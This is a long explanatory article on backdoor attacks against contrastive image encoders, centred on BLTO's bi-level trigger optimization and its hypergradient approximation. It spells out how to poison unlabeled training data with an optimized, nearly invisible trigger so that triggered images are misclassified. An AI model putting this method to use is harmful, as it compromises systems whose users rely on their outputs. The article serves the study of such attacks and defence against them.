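# Bi-Level Trigger Optimization Against Contrastive Image Encoders

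## What is a backdoor in a contrastive image encoder?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that other programs use in place of the pixels. Contrastive learning trains such an encoder without human labels. The training program makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and adjusts the network until both copies get similar vectors. Developers can then train a small classifier on top of the encoder with few labeled examples. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in such a system. The system classifies ordinary images as well as before, but it assigns images that carry a particular mark, called the trigger, to a category the attacker chose.

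In the attacks relevant here, the attacker slips altered pictures into the training data, which is called data poisoning, but never touches the victim's code or computers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to study backdoors in this kind of training, which uses no labels. They pointed to SEER, an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram images, and said they were sure nobody had looked through them. Inspecting images by hand takes about as much work as labeling them, which is the work people train without labels to avoid.

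In the early attacks, the attacker fixed the trigger in advance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that contrastive training itself weakens such triggers. They proposed BLTO, which optimizes the trigger against a simulated victim.

### One image through contrastive training

Take a photograph of a truck. The program makes two views of it, each with its own random draw of augmentations such as cropping, mirroring and recoloring. One view might show the cab in gray, the other the whole truck, mirrored and slightly too blue. SimSiam, a method that Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced and that BLTO uses for its simulated victim, passes both views through the same encoder f and gets two vectors, z₁ and z₂. A second, small network h, the predictor, turns z₁ into p₁ and z₂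 into p₂. Training then compares the prediction from one view with the vector of the other:

D(p₁, z₂) = − (p₁ / ‖p₁‖) · (z₂ / ‖z₂‖)

The symbol ‖p₁‖ stands for the length of p₁, so each fraction is a vector of length 1, and the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. D is −1 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. If the two fractions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), D would be −0.6. The loss for the whole image treats both views alike:

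L = ½ D(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½ D(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

The program averages L over all images and changes f and h in small steps that lower this average. When computing each step, it treats the vector inside stopgrad, the stop-gradient, as a constant. The first term therefore moves p₁ toward z₂ without moving z₂, and the second term likewise moves p₂ toward z₁ without moving z₁.

This matters because the loss has a useless solution. If f gives every image the same vector, all views match perfectly and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. Chen and He observed this collapse when they removed the stop-gradient. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, a linear classifier on the encoder's features was 67.7% accurate with the stop-gradient and 0.1% accurate, which is chance, without it. Removing the predictor was just as harmful. It is less clear why the stop-gradient helps. Chen and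 He hypothesized that it makes training alternate between two sets of unknowns, solving for one while holding the other fixed.

(Sun and colleagues print the SimSiam loss with the small network inside the stop-gradient. Read literally, that would leave the small network untrained, and Chen and He got 1.5% accuracy when they froze theirs at random values. It is probably a slip of notation.)

Other methods prevent the collapse with negative pairs, that is, with views of different images that the loss pushes apart. For two views x and y of one image, the loss is

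− log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(xᵢ)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

where all vectors have length 1, the xᵢ are views of other images, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the most similar of those other images dominate the sum. SimCLR takes them from the same training batch and MoCo v2 from a stored queue. BYOL has no negative pairs, like SimSiam, and uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder to supply the vectors that the predictor must match. Strictly speaking only SimCLR and MoCo v2 contrast anything. The attack literature calls all four contrastive anyway, as do Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, who re-tested six attacks on them.

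### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, described the outcome of this training by two properties. Since the vectors have length 1, they all lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Alignment means that views of one image lie close together on it. Its measure, in the squared version, is

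alignment loss = average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over pairs of views x, y of the same image.

Uniformity means that the vectors of different images spread evenly over the sphere:

uniformity loss = log of the average of exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over pairs x, y drawn independently,

with t a positive constant. For t = 2, two images at the same spot contribute exp(0) = 1 to the average, and two at opposite ends of the sphere, a distance of 2 apart, contribute exp(−8), or about 0.0003. Lower values of both losses mean more alignment and more uniformity.

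Wang and Isola proved that the loss with negative pairs splits into two terms as the number of negatives approaches infinity. A perfectly aligned encoder minimizes the first term, and a perfectly uniform encoder, if one exists, minimizes the second. No encoder can be both on a finite set of images, because perfect alignment leaves only one point on the sphere per image. Training therefore produces an encoder that trades some alignment for uniformity.

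The theorem does not cover SimSiam, which has no negatives. Sun and colleagues attribute the same spreading effect to SimSiam's stop-gradient, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chen and He found that the standard deviation of each vector entry stayed near 1/√d, where d is the number of entries, as it would for vectors pointing in random directions. This is consistent with uniformity but does not prove that SimSiam optimizes it.

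The sphere also explains why a simple classifier is enough afterwards. If the vectors of all trucks lie in one cap of the sphere, a linear classifier can separate them from everything else with a single flat cut. It will then also classify any other image whose vector lands in that cap as a truck.

### From a poisoned image to a wrong answer

In the attack of Saha and colleagues, an attacker whose target category is Rottweilers pastes the trigger onto pictures of Rottweilers and leaves them on the web for the victim to collect. The victim trains an encoder on the whole collection without labels, then trains a linear classifier on the encoder's features using a small labeled set with no poisoned images. In Saha and colleagues' tests, this set was 1% or 10% of the training data. The finished system classifies ordinary pictures normally. But when somebody pastes the trigger onto a picture of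 a bus, the encoder gives the picture features like those of Rottweilers, and the classifier labels it a Rottweiler. Cleaning the labeled data would not help, because the backdoor is in the encoder.

The poisoning rate of a backdoor attack is the share of the whole training set that carries the trigger. Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories with about 1,300 training images in each. They put the trigger on half the images of one category, about 650, which gave a poisoning rate of 0.5%. A low rate can still mean that much of the target category is poisoned. At a rate of 1% on the same data, every image in the target category carries the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, 1% means 500 images, a tenth of one category.

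In one of their runs the target was "goose" and the victim used BYOL. The researchers pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 test images, 4,950 of which show something other than a goose. A classifier on a clean encoder took 10 of these for geese; on the poisoned encoder it took 2,635. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that end up in the target category, was thus about 53%. Clean accuracy, measured on the test images without the trigger, was 62.0%, against 60.0% for the clean encoder, so a victim who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing. (Goose was a favorable draw. With "vacuum cleaner" as the target and a different patch, the same procedure produced 289 false positives.)

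Even an encoder with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. Sun and colleagues list an ASR of 9.97% on CIFAR-10 for a SimCLR encoder without one. An encoder with 90% clean accuracy (which they call "backdoor accuracy") is unlikely to mistake a tenth of all cats and ships for trucks, so the figure suggests that they count real trucks as successes. An ASR of 10% on ten categories therefore means that the attack had no effect, as does an ASR of about 1% on a hundred categories.

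### How an attack works without labels

In supervised learning, an attacker can paste a trigger onto a picture of a cat, label it "truck" and let training connect the two. Contrastive training uses no labels. It learns only from the fact that two views of the same image belong together, so the attacker has to put the trigger and the target category into the same image. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which compares both settings, points out that this is why attacks of this type usually poison only pictures of the target category. The attacker therefore needs some pictures of that category, called reference images.

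The same comparison showed that in the plotted supervised attack, the poisoned images and the real images of the target category shared a label but formed separate clusters in feature space. In the contrastive attack, the two clusters largely overlapped. A supervised model can learn to label both trucks and images containing the trigger as "truck" without giving them similar features. A contrastive encoder outputs features rather than labels, so its backdoor consists of the overlap between the two clusters.

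Researchers disagree somewhat about how the overlap arises. Sun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that random cropping may leave the trigger in one view and the truck in the other, and that alignment then pulls the two together. Saha and colleagues tested this on MoCo v2 by allowing the trigger into only one of the two views. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. They concluded that their attack probably does not depend on such split views. They hypothesize instead that a rigid patch present in both views is easy for the encoder to detect, and that because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance.

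The control is evidence against split views as the main way a pasted patch works on MoCo v2, but it provides little evidence about attacks that create the split on purpose. One such attack is Noisy Alignment, from 2025, which Dai and colleagues found highly effective. It builds composite images in which one crop is likely to contain the trigger and the other the target object.

Saha and colleagues have better evidence for the broader point that encoders learn the trigger because they are trained to match two views. They ran the attack on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that learn from puzzles and rotations and never compare views. These produced only 58 and 63 false positives on average, compared with 1,442 for BYOL. Both methods are also poor encoders, with about 20% accuracy, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts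 of an image, is a stronger encoder, with about 64% accuracy. It produced 82 false positives, but the researchers had retrained the whole network on clean labeled data, which may have removed part of the backdoor.

### Two triggers fixed in advance

SSL-Backdoor, an attack by Saha and colleagues, uses a small, plainly visible square of blurry colored blotches as its trigger. On ImageNet-100, the square measured 50 by 50 pixels. Attackers paste the same square at a random place in each reference image and, at test time, at a random place in any image they want the system to misread.

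Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed a trigger that is hard to see and hard to crop away. Their attack, CTRL, separates an image's brightness from its two color channels and changes only the color channels, because people are bad at noticing small changes in color. It uses the discrete cosine transform to express each block of pixels in those channels as a sum of wave patterns, strengthens a few chosen waves by a fixed amount, and converts the result back into an image. The pattern repeats across the whole image, so almost any crop still contains it. The attacker can use a faint version for the training images, which have to pass inspection, and a stronger one at test time, by default twice as strong.

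Li and colleagues also worked out why a trigger that survives in both views should attach itself to the target category. Let x be a clean image of that category, r the trigger and x′ the image with the trigger in it, and suppose that the encoder mixes the two in proportion:

f(x′) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the features. With a plus sign for the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise becomes

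f(x′)·f(x′⁺) = (1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

The first term is the clean image's agreement with itself, and the second is the trigger's agreement with itself. The bracketed expression is the similarity between the trigger and the target image, which training raises along with the rest. For α = 0.3, the three weights are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.21. The last weight approaches 0 as α approaches 0 or 1, so a trigger can be too faint or too strong.

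An experiment on CIFAR-10 showed the rise and fall that proportional mixing predicts. For images with the trigger, the researchers measured what share of the 100 nearest neighbors in feature space belonged to the target category. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate (ASR) followed the same pattern a little later. A supervised backdoor showed no such decline and stayed near 100%. Proportional mixing is an assumption, and the researchers say it holds only approximately and for certain encoders.

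### Why a fixed trigger can fail

Neither trigger is reliable. When Dai and colleagues re-ran both on CIFAR-10, the patch's attack success rate ranged from 13% to 39% and CTRL's from chance to 98%, depending on the victim's training method. Sun and colleagues give two reasons for such failures.

One problem is that augmentations can damage the trigger. A crop can cut off part of a patch or miss it entirely. If a random crop caught the patch half the time, both views would contain it only a quarter of the time, and the one-view experiment suggests that the other poisoned pairs contribute little. When Li and colleagues fixed the patch in the lower right corner, where crops often miss it, its ASR with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 dropped from 33.2% to 10.5%, about chance for ten classes. CTRL withstands cropping but is vulnerable to blur. When Sun and colleagues added Gaussian blur to the victim's augmentations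 on ImageNet-100, CTRL's ASR fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. Blurring averages neighboring pixels, which would flatten the fine waves that make up the trigger. An attacker who picks the pattern by hand has to guess which augmentations the victim will use.

Their other reason is uniformity. Training treats two poisoned trucks as different images, so it pushes their vectors apart. A fixed trigger is the only thing that all poisoned images share exactly. If the encoder gives the trigger weight, the vectors of those images become more similar, which raises the uniformity loss. Uniformity therefore works against the association that alignment builds.

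This second argument is less direct than the first. Uniformity also pushes clean trucks apart, yet they still end up near one another, so it cannot erase everything that images have in common. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about one in a hundred of the images that SimCLR pushes away from a poisoned truck also carries the trigger. However, the exponentials in the loss give the most similar images the most weight, and a shared trigger makes images similar. The balance between these effects has to be measured, and Sun and colleagues tracked both losses on poisoned images during SimCLR training.

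If they are right, a better trigger would survive whatever augmentations the victim applies and would also vary from image to image, so that uniformity would counteract it less. Li and colleagues chose CTRL's waves by rule of thumb, which they listed as a limitation, and left open how to optimize the trigger.

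## How does bi-level trigger optimization work?

BLTO, which Sun and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, uses optimization to find a trigger. A natural way to score a candidate trigger is by how close triggered images are to images of the target category in an encoder's feature space. But the trigger has to work on the victim's encoder, which has not been trained yet. The victim will train it on data that include the attacker's poisoned images, so every change to the trigger also changes the encoder.

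Sun and colleagues therefore pose a bi-level problem, meaning one optimization problem nested inside another. The outer problem is to find a trigger that brings triggered images as close as possible to the reference images in an encoder's feature space. The inner problem is to train that encoder, using contrastive learning, on data poisoned with the same trigger. Since the attacker cannot train the victim's encoder, the method uses a surrogate encoder instead.

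Dai and colleagues recount that the 2022 attack PoisonedEncoder also started from two nested problems. In that attack, the attacker chooses the poisoned images directly, aiming to move preselected pictures into the target category. Because solving the nested problem would have required the victim's gradients and clean data, PoisonedEncoder instead pastes each selected picture next to a reference image so that random crops pair the two. BLTO works on the nested problem itself, using a surrogate whose gradients the attacker can compute.

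### The objective in symbols

In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the outer problem is

maximize over ψ the average of S( f_θ(t₁(g_ψ(x))), f_θ(t₂(x_r)) )

and the inner problem is the condition that

θ minimizes the average of L(x; θ) over all images x in D_b, where D_b = D ∪ g_ψ(x_r).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the CIFAR-10 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| g_ψ | Trigger generator with weights ψ: takes an image, returns it with the trigger | Changes no color value by more than 8 out of 255 |
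| f_θ | Surrogate encoder with weights θ | ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers |
| D | Clean set | 49,500 training images |
| x_r | Reference images | 500 trucks |
| D_b | Poisoned set: the clean set plus the triggered reference images | 50,000 images, 1% of them triggered |
| t₁, t₂ | Augmentations, drawn at random | Cropping, mirroring, recoloring, graying, blurring |
| S | Similarity of two feature vectors | Higher when the vectors are more alike, as with the cosine of their angle |
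| L | Contrastive training loss | The SimSiam loss |

Suppose x is a picture of a cat. The generator adds the trigger, t₁ crops and recolors the result, and the surrogate turns it into a feature vector. A truck picture without a trigger goes through its own random augmentation, t₂, and the same surrogate. S measures how alike the two vectors are, averaged over many pictures of cats, dogs, ships and so on, many trucks and many draws of augmentations. The comparison leaves out SimSiam's predictor and uses the encoder's features directly, as the victim's classifier will.

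The weights ψ appear in both problems. They determine what the triggered cat image looks like. They also determine D_b, which determines the encoder that maps the image to a vector.

Although the objective compares individual images, it amounts to aiming at a single point. Let u be the vector of a triggered image and let v₁, v₂, … be the vectors of the reference views, all of length 1. If S is the cosine, then

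average of u·vᵢ = u·m, where m is the average of the vᵢ.

Suppose two references lie 20 degrees to either side of the horizontal axis and a triggered image lies at 60 degrees. The cosines between the triggered image and the references are 0.77 and 0.17, which average 0.47. The mean vector m of the references lies on the axis and has length 0.94, and multiplying 0.94 by the cosine of 60 degrees also gives 0.47. The average cosine reaches its maximum of 0.94 when the triggered image points along m, so maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the angle to the "target center" m.

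What the clean set contains differs between experiments. On CIFAR-10 it still includes 4,500 ordinary trucks. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of its 100 categories, Sun and colleagues used 500 apples as reference images, and so left no apple in the clean set. On ImageNet-100 they used 1,300 images of the nautilus, again about the whole category. In those two experiments, then, nearly every target image in the surrogate's training data carries the trigger. This probably makes the trigger easier to associate with the category, since few or no clean examples show the encoder what an apple looks like without it. (Dai and colleagues' restatement differs slightly: it keeps the reference images in the clean set, so that the surrogate trains on each of them with and without the trigger.)

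### A network in place of one pattern

BLTO's generator is a neural network that computes a separate perturbation for each picture. Sun and colleagues took its architecture from TTP, an attack that Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. TTP's generator alters pictures so that classifiers mistake them for a chosen category, without poisoning the classifiers' training data.

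The attacker must be able to add the trigger to pictures that were not available during the search. A fixed pattern or a fresh optimization for each picture would allow this, but Naseer and colleagues found that perturbations optimized picture by picture rarely work on any network other than the one used to make them. When a standard method of this kind was run against VGG-19, that network assigned 95.7% of the pictures to the chosen category, but the same pictures worked on DenseNet-121 only 0.3% of the time. TTP's generator reached 97.4% and 45.5%. Once trained, it also needs only a single pass to process a new picture.

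Some of that advantage came from how Naseer and colleagues trained their generator. An older generator with a different training objective reached only 16.2% on DenseNet-121. TTP matches the distribution of perturbed pictures' features to that of target pictures' features, whereas BLTO uses the plain similarity above. TTP's transfer rates are therefore a reason to try a generator, but they don't carry over to BLTO. TTP also trains its generator against one fixed network, while BLTO uses a surrogate that keeps training on the generator's own output.

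A generator can also vary the trigger from image to image, which Sun and colleagues argue makes uniformity less of an obstacle. However, the objective does not reward variation and would allow a generator that adds the same pattern every time. The paper says that the pattern "could differ across instances" and illustrates it with one ImageNet-100 picture, where the trigger is a set of tentacle-like shapes spread across the whole image.

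### What the bound of 8/255 allows

Without a limit, the generator could draw a truck over the cat. Sun and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much it can change any color value. An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With a bound of 8/255, each number can go up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) can become anything from (112, 56, 192) to (128, 72, 208).

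In TTP the program enforces such a bound by clipping. If x is the original value, y the value the generator proposes and ε the bound, the new value is

x′ = min( x + ε, max( y, x − ε ) ),

cut off at 0 and 255 where necessary. For x = 120 and ε = 8, a proposal of 150 becomes 128, while a proposal of 118 stays as it is. (TTP also smooths the generator's output first, to remove fine detail.)

The bound applies to each value separately, so the generator may change all of them at once. With three color values per pixel, a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 has about 150,000. Many small changes that follow a common pattern can move a feature vector a long way. Still, 8 is a tight limit for this kind of attack. Naseer and colleagues allowed 16 or 32, although they attacked networks that had not trained on poisoned data and so had not learned to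 respond to the perturbation.

A small bound does not guarantee that the trigger is invisible. Dai and colleagues compared clean and poisoned images using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. BLTO scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10, the same as CTRL, but 0.83 on ImageNet-100, where CTRL scored 0.99. They suggest that the optimization is sensitive to how complex the images are. SSL-Backdoor's visible pasted patch also scored 0.99 on ImageNet-100, because SSIM averages over the whole image and a small patch leaves most of it unchanged. Two other measures, one designed to match human judgments of similarity, ranked the attacks in the same order. These scores measure how much of an image has changed, and a person looking for something suspicious might well notice the patch before BLTO's pattern. Dai and colleagues describe that pattern as clear when shown alone and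 nearly imperceptible in the poisoned image.

### One round of the algorithm

Solving the nested problem exactly would mean training a new surrogate to the end for every trigger one wanted to try. BLTO alternates between the two problems instead. It starts with random weights for both the generator and the surrogate and then repeats the following round N times:

1. **Build the poisoned set.** The program runs the current generator on the reference images and adds the results to the clean set.
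2. **Train the surrogate for K steps.** In each step it draws a batch from the poisoned set, makes two views of every image and changes θ slightly to lower the SimSiam loss.
3. **Freeze the surrogate.** Its weights stay as they were after the last of the K steps.
4. **Train the generator for J steps.** In each step the program draws a batch from the clean set, adds the trigger, and compares views of the triggered images with views of the reference images. It then changes ψ slightly to raise the similarity.

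Step 2 is the inner loop, and each of the J updates in step 4 is an outer step. The poisoned set does not change during the K surrogate steps. In the next round, the attacker rebuilds it with the improved generator and continues training the surrogate from where it stopped. After the last round, the attacker keeps the generator and no longer needs the surrogate. N, K and J determine how much computation the search takes.

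Freezing the surrogate keeps its weights constant, but gradients still pass through it. To update ψ, the program backpropagates from the similarity through the encoder and the augmentation to the pixels, then into the generator. This calculation leaves out the effect of ψ on the surrogate's training.

One sign in the published algorithm has to be read with care. Sun and colleagues print the outer step as

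ψ ← ψ − η ∇_ψ S(…),

where ∇_ψ S is the gradient, the direction of change in ψ that raises S fastest, and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the step go the other way, so S falls, although the objective is to maximize it. Taken literally, the algorithm would train a generator to move triggered cats away from trucks. The similarity must enter as a negative loss, ℓ = −S:

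ψ ← ψ − η ∇_ψ ℓ = ψ + η ∇_ψ S.

This slip is easy to make because the function that compares two vectors in Chen and He's published SimSiam code returns the negative cosine, and the minus sign would be correct for that function. But in Sun and colleagues' formula for the training loss, S has a minus sign in front of it, so S must be a similarity.

### Different images in the two stages

The generator adds the trigger to different images in steps 1 and 4. For the surrogate's training, it alters only the reference images, so on CIFAR-10 every triggered image in the poisoned set is a truck. In the outer step, it alters images from the clean set, where 45,000 of the 49,500 images show something other than a truck. The outer step also uses the reference images, but without the trigger, because they serve as the goal.

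This division copies what will happen to the victim. In the victim's unlabeled data, the trigger appears only on trucks, but once the finished system is in use, the attacker wants to put the trigger on a cat or a ship. Neither the victim nor the surrogate is trained on a triggered cat. The outer step therefore measures, and improves, how well an association learned from triggered trucks transfers to images that did not have the trigger during the surrogate's training.

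When discussing their results, Sun and colleagues say the outer optimization adds the trigger to images of the target category. In their equation and algorithm, however, the inner loop does this. On CIFAR-10, about one in eleven images in the outer batches is a truck, the target category, but only because the clean set includes trucks.

The outer step therefore never measures how well the triggered trucks work as poison. A trigger could make a cat closely resemble a truck to the current surrogate and yet be of little use in the training data, for example if the encoder soon learned to ignore it. BLTO detects such a failure only indirectly, when the similarity drops after the next K steps of training and the generator has to raise it again.

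### Why both sides are augmented

The augmentation t₁ acts on the finished triggered image, so it can damage the trigger just as the victim's augmentations can. If a draw of t₁ keeps only the upper left corner, the generator's changes elsewhere don't affect the similarity, and that draw gives no reason to adjust them. A trigger confined to the lower right corner would fail in many draws, so a trigger that works from almost any part of the image does better on average. Sun and colleagues include Gaussian blur in the augmentations for this search, although the victim in their default experiments does not use it.

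TTP crops or recolors the picture before the generator perturbs it, so the perturbation always reaches the network intact. Naseer and colleagues designed it this way to find patterns that suit many versions of a picture. When an attacker poisons training data, however, the victim will crop and recolor the trigger along with the picture. BLTO reproduces this by adding the trigger before augmenting the picture.

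TTP also does not augment its target pictures, whereas BLTO augments the reference images too. The likely reason is that the outer comparison then has the same form as the one in contrastive training, except that one view comes from a triggered cat and the other from a truck. When the score is high, the surrogate gives the two pictures features as similar as those of two views of one picture. Without the reference augmentation t₂, the generator would be trained to match the feature vectors of 500 uncropped photographs, and it could improve its score by imitating their particular framing or tint. This would help little against a victim's encoder, because contrastive training trains it to disregard such details.

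### An example in the plane

This example uses invented numbers only to illustrate how the two stages interact. Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, but the ones here have two for simplicity. The target center is the vector (1, 0), and the example follows one triggered cat image, whose feature vector also has length 1.

| Moment | What has just changed | Angle to the target center | Vector of the triggered cat | Cosine |
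|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 |
| After an outer step | The trigger | 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.94 |
| After surrogate training | The encoder | 35° | (0.82, 0.57) | 0.82 |
| After the next outer step | The trigger | 10° | (0.98, 0.17) | 0.98 |

The outer steps change the picture by no more than 8 in any color value while the encoder stays fixed. During surrogate training, the generator stays fixed and the encoder changes. This moves all the vectors, including those of the trucks, so the angle in the table is measured from the target center's new position.

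Suppose a classifier accepted everything within 30 degrees of the truck center as a truck. The trigger from the first outer step would work on the current encoder, where the triggered cat is at 20 degrees, but fail after a little more training moved the cat to 35 degrees. The second outer step starts from 35 degrees, and the trigger it finds has some margin. Ideally, training pushes the image back less each round because the generator now uses features that the encoder keeps, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Surrogate training can also move the triggered cat closer to the truck center without any help from the generator. This happens if aligning the views of triggered trucks leads the encoder to treat the trigger as part of a truck's appearance.

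In the example, moving from 60 to 20 degrees raised the cosine by 0.44, while moving from 35 to 10 degrees raised it by only 0.16. At an angle φ, the cosine changes at a rate of sin φ, which is 0.87 at 60 degrees and 0.17 at 10. Images still far from the trucks therefore tend to influence the generator more than images in the same batch that are already close.

### Restarting the surrogate

Sun and colleagues occasionally reset the surrogate's weights to new random values but keep the generator's weights. They say this helps the search escape a local optimum, meaning a trigger that no small change improves although better ones exist.

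*MetaPoison* (2020), an earlier poisoning attack on image classifiers, relies on the same technique. It uses a group of surrogates at different stages of training, and each one restarts from random weights after a set number of passes through the data. The poisoned images therefore have to work from many different starting points and at any stage of training. This matters here too, because the victim will start from random weights that the attacker cannot know, and a trigger fitted to the peculiarities of one surrogate would be of little use.

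BLTO uses a single surrogate encoder and restarts it periodically, so the generator trains against different stages of the encoder's training. Shortly after a restart, the encoder has learned almost nothing, and just before the next one it has trained for longer. Restarting also removes a difference between the surrogate and the victim. The victim trains only on the final version of the trigger, but over many rounds the surrogate also trains on earlier versions that the generator no longer produces, and its features may still reflect them.

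## How is the inner training loop approximated?

BLTO's outer step keeps the surrogate encoder fixed, although the surrogate's weights also depend on the trigger. A trigger could bring the encoder's features for a triggered cat image closer to those for truck images either by changing the cat image or by changing what the encoder learns from poisoned truck images. BLTO's gradient includes only the first effect, and the second is picked up later, when the surrogate is trained again. Other poisoning attacks that start from a nested problem use different approximations, and most of them could not have used this one.

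### The two terms of the hypergradient

Let F(ψ, θ) be the attacker's loss, which for BLTO is the negative of the similarity between triggered images and reference images. Let L(ψ, θ) be the surrogate's training loss, which depends on ψ because the generator makes the poisoned images. If θ*(ψ) stands for the weights that training reaches with the trigger ψ, the attacker has to minimize F(ψ, θ*(ψ)). By the chain rule, its derivative is

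dF/dψ = ∂F/∂ψ + (∂F/∂θ) (dθ*/dψ).

This full derivative is called the hypergradient. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) calls its two terms the direct and indirect gradients. That paper studies settings that developers choose before training, such as regularization strength, but the same mathematics applies here.

In BLTO, the direct term measures how F changes when the generator alters the cat slightly differently and the encoder stays fixed. Ordinary backpropagation computes it. The indirect term measures how F changes through the encoder's training. The generator also alters the 500 trucks differently, so an encoder trained on them ends up with different weights, which move both the triggered cat and the clean trucks in feature space. The difficult factor in this term is dθ*/dψ, which describes how the weights at the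 end of a full training run change with the trigger.

The implicit function theorem gives this factor without following the run. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

∂L/∂θ = 0 at θ = θ*(ψ).

If ψ changes a little and training finishes again, the gradient is again zero. The left-hand side therefore does not change with ψ, and its derivative must vanish:

∂²L/∂θ∂ψ + (∂²L/∂θ²) (dθ*/dψ) = 0.

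Solving for dθ*/dψ and inserting the result into the hypergradient gives

dF/dψ = ∂F/∂ψ − (∂F/∂θ) [∂²L/∂θ²]⁻¹ (∂²L/∂θ∂ψ).

The mixed derivative on the right measures how much a change in the trigger changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to each weight. The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of that loss. Its inverse converts the gradient changes into weight changes, which are larger where the loss is flatter. Computing the inverse exactly for n weights usually takes on the order of n³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of weights.

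BLTO's outer step treats the surrogate's weights as constants, which sets the second term to zero. Sun and colleagues call the alternation an interleaving update and do not discuss the missing term.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that the trigger and the encoder each consisted of a single number. Let the training loss be L = ½(θ − 0.5ψ)², so that training always ends at θ = 0.5ψ, and let the attacker's loss be

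F = ½(ψ − 1)² + ½(θ − 2)².

The first part is smallest at ψ = 1 and the second at θ = 2, but the attacker can influence θ only by changing ψ.

Alternation holds θ fixed and lowers F by changing ψ. Only the first part of F then depends on ψ, so the outer steps bring ψ to 1 whatever θ is. Training then moves θ to 0.5, and the next round changes neither value. The final loss is 0 + ½ · 1.5² = 1.125.

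For the exact solution, the direct term is ψ − 1. The Hessian is 1 and the mixed derivative is −0.5, so dθ*/dψ = 0.5 and the indirect term is 0.5(θ − 2) = 0.25ψ − 1. The two terms add up to 1.25ψ − 2, which is zero at ψ = 1.6. At that point, θ = 0.8 and the loss is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.90.

| ψ | θ after training | Loss F | Direct term | Indirect term | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.500 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
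| 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At ψ = 1, the direct term is zero, so alternation stops even though raising ψ would still lower the loss. More rounds or smaller steps would not help. Neither would training the surrogate more carefully, since θ is already the exact inner solution.

So alternation can converge to a point that does not solve the bi-level problem, and the same is true with deep networks. The gap in the example, a fifth of the loss, depends on the numbers chosen and doesn't indicate the size of the gap in BLTO. With the same training but F = ½(ψ + θ − 2)², the gap is zero, because alternation converges to ψ = 4/3, where F reaches its minimum of 0. In general, the gradient term that alternation omits at its stopping point is the product of ∂F/∂θ and dθ*/dψ, which is zero if either factor is zero.

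BLTO resembles this second case in one respect. Its trigger and encoder both affect the angle between a triggered image and the trucks, so each outer step responds to how training has just changed that angle. If the generator can bring triggered cats almost exactly to the target center, the indirect term has little left to improve except how tightly the trucks cluster. Nobody has measured how large this term is for BLTO.

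Deep networks also differ from the example in that θ*(ψ) is not really a function, since training ends at different weights depending on the random initialization and batch order. The attacker needs a trigger that works on the victim, which doesn't have to be the best one for the surrogate. A more exact solution for the surrogate could work less well on the victim.

### Why most poisoning attacks need the indirect term

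Lorraine and colleagues call a problem pure-response when the outer variables affect the outer loss only by changing the trained weights. The direct term of the gradient is then always zero, so a method that drops the indirect term has no gradient to follow.

In many poisoning attacks, the optimized changes affect predictions only through training. In *MetaPoison*, the attacker wants the victim to label a particular photograph of a parrot as a dog, without altering that photograph. The attacker changes only training images, so if the network is frozen, those changes can't affect the prediction for the parrot. *Sleeper Agent*, by Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), does use a trigger at test time, a small colorful patch, but the attacker fixes the patch in advance. The method optimizes faint changes to training images that don't contain the patch, and these changes also act only through training.

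BLTO's generator alters both the training images and the test images, so its gradient has a direct term, and BLTO can drop the indirect one. Lorraine and colleagues note that the direct term alone can be useful in zero-sum games such as generative adversarial networks, where an image generator and a detector of generated images train against each other. They also note that it does not work for nested problems in general. BLTO is not zero-sum, because the victim's contrastive loss is not the opposite of the attacker's loss, so neither observation is enough to tell whether dropping the indirect term is a good shortcut here.

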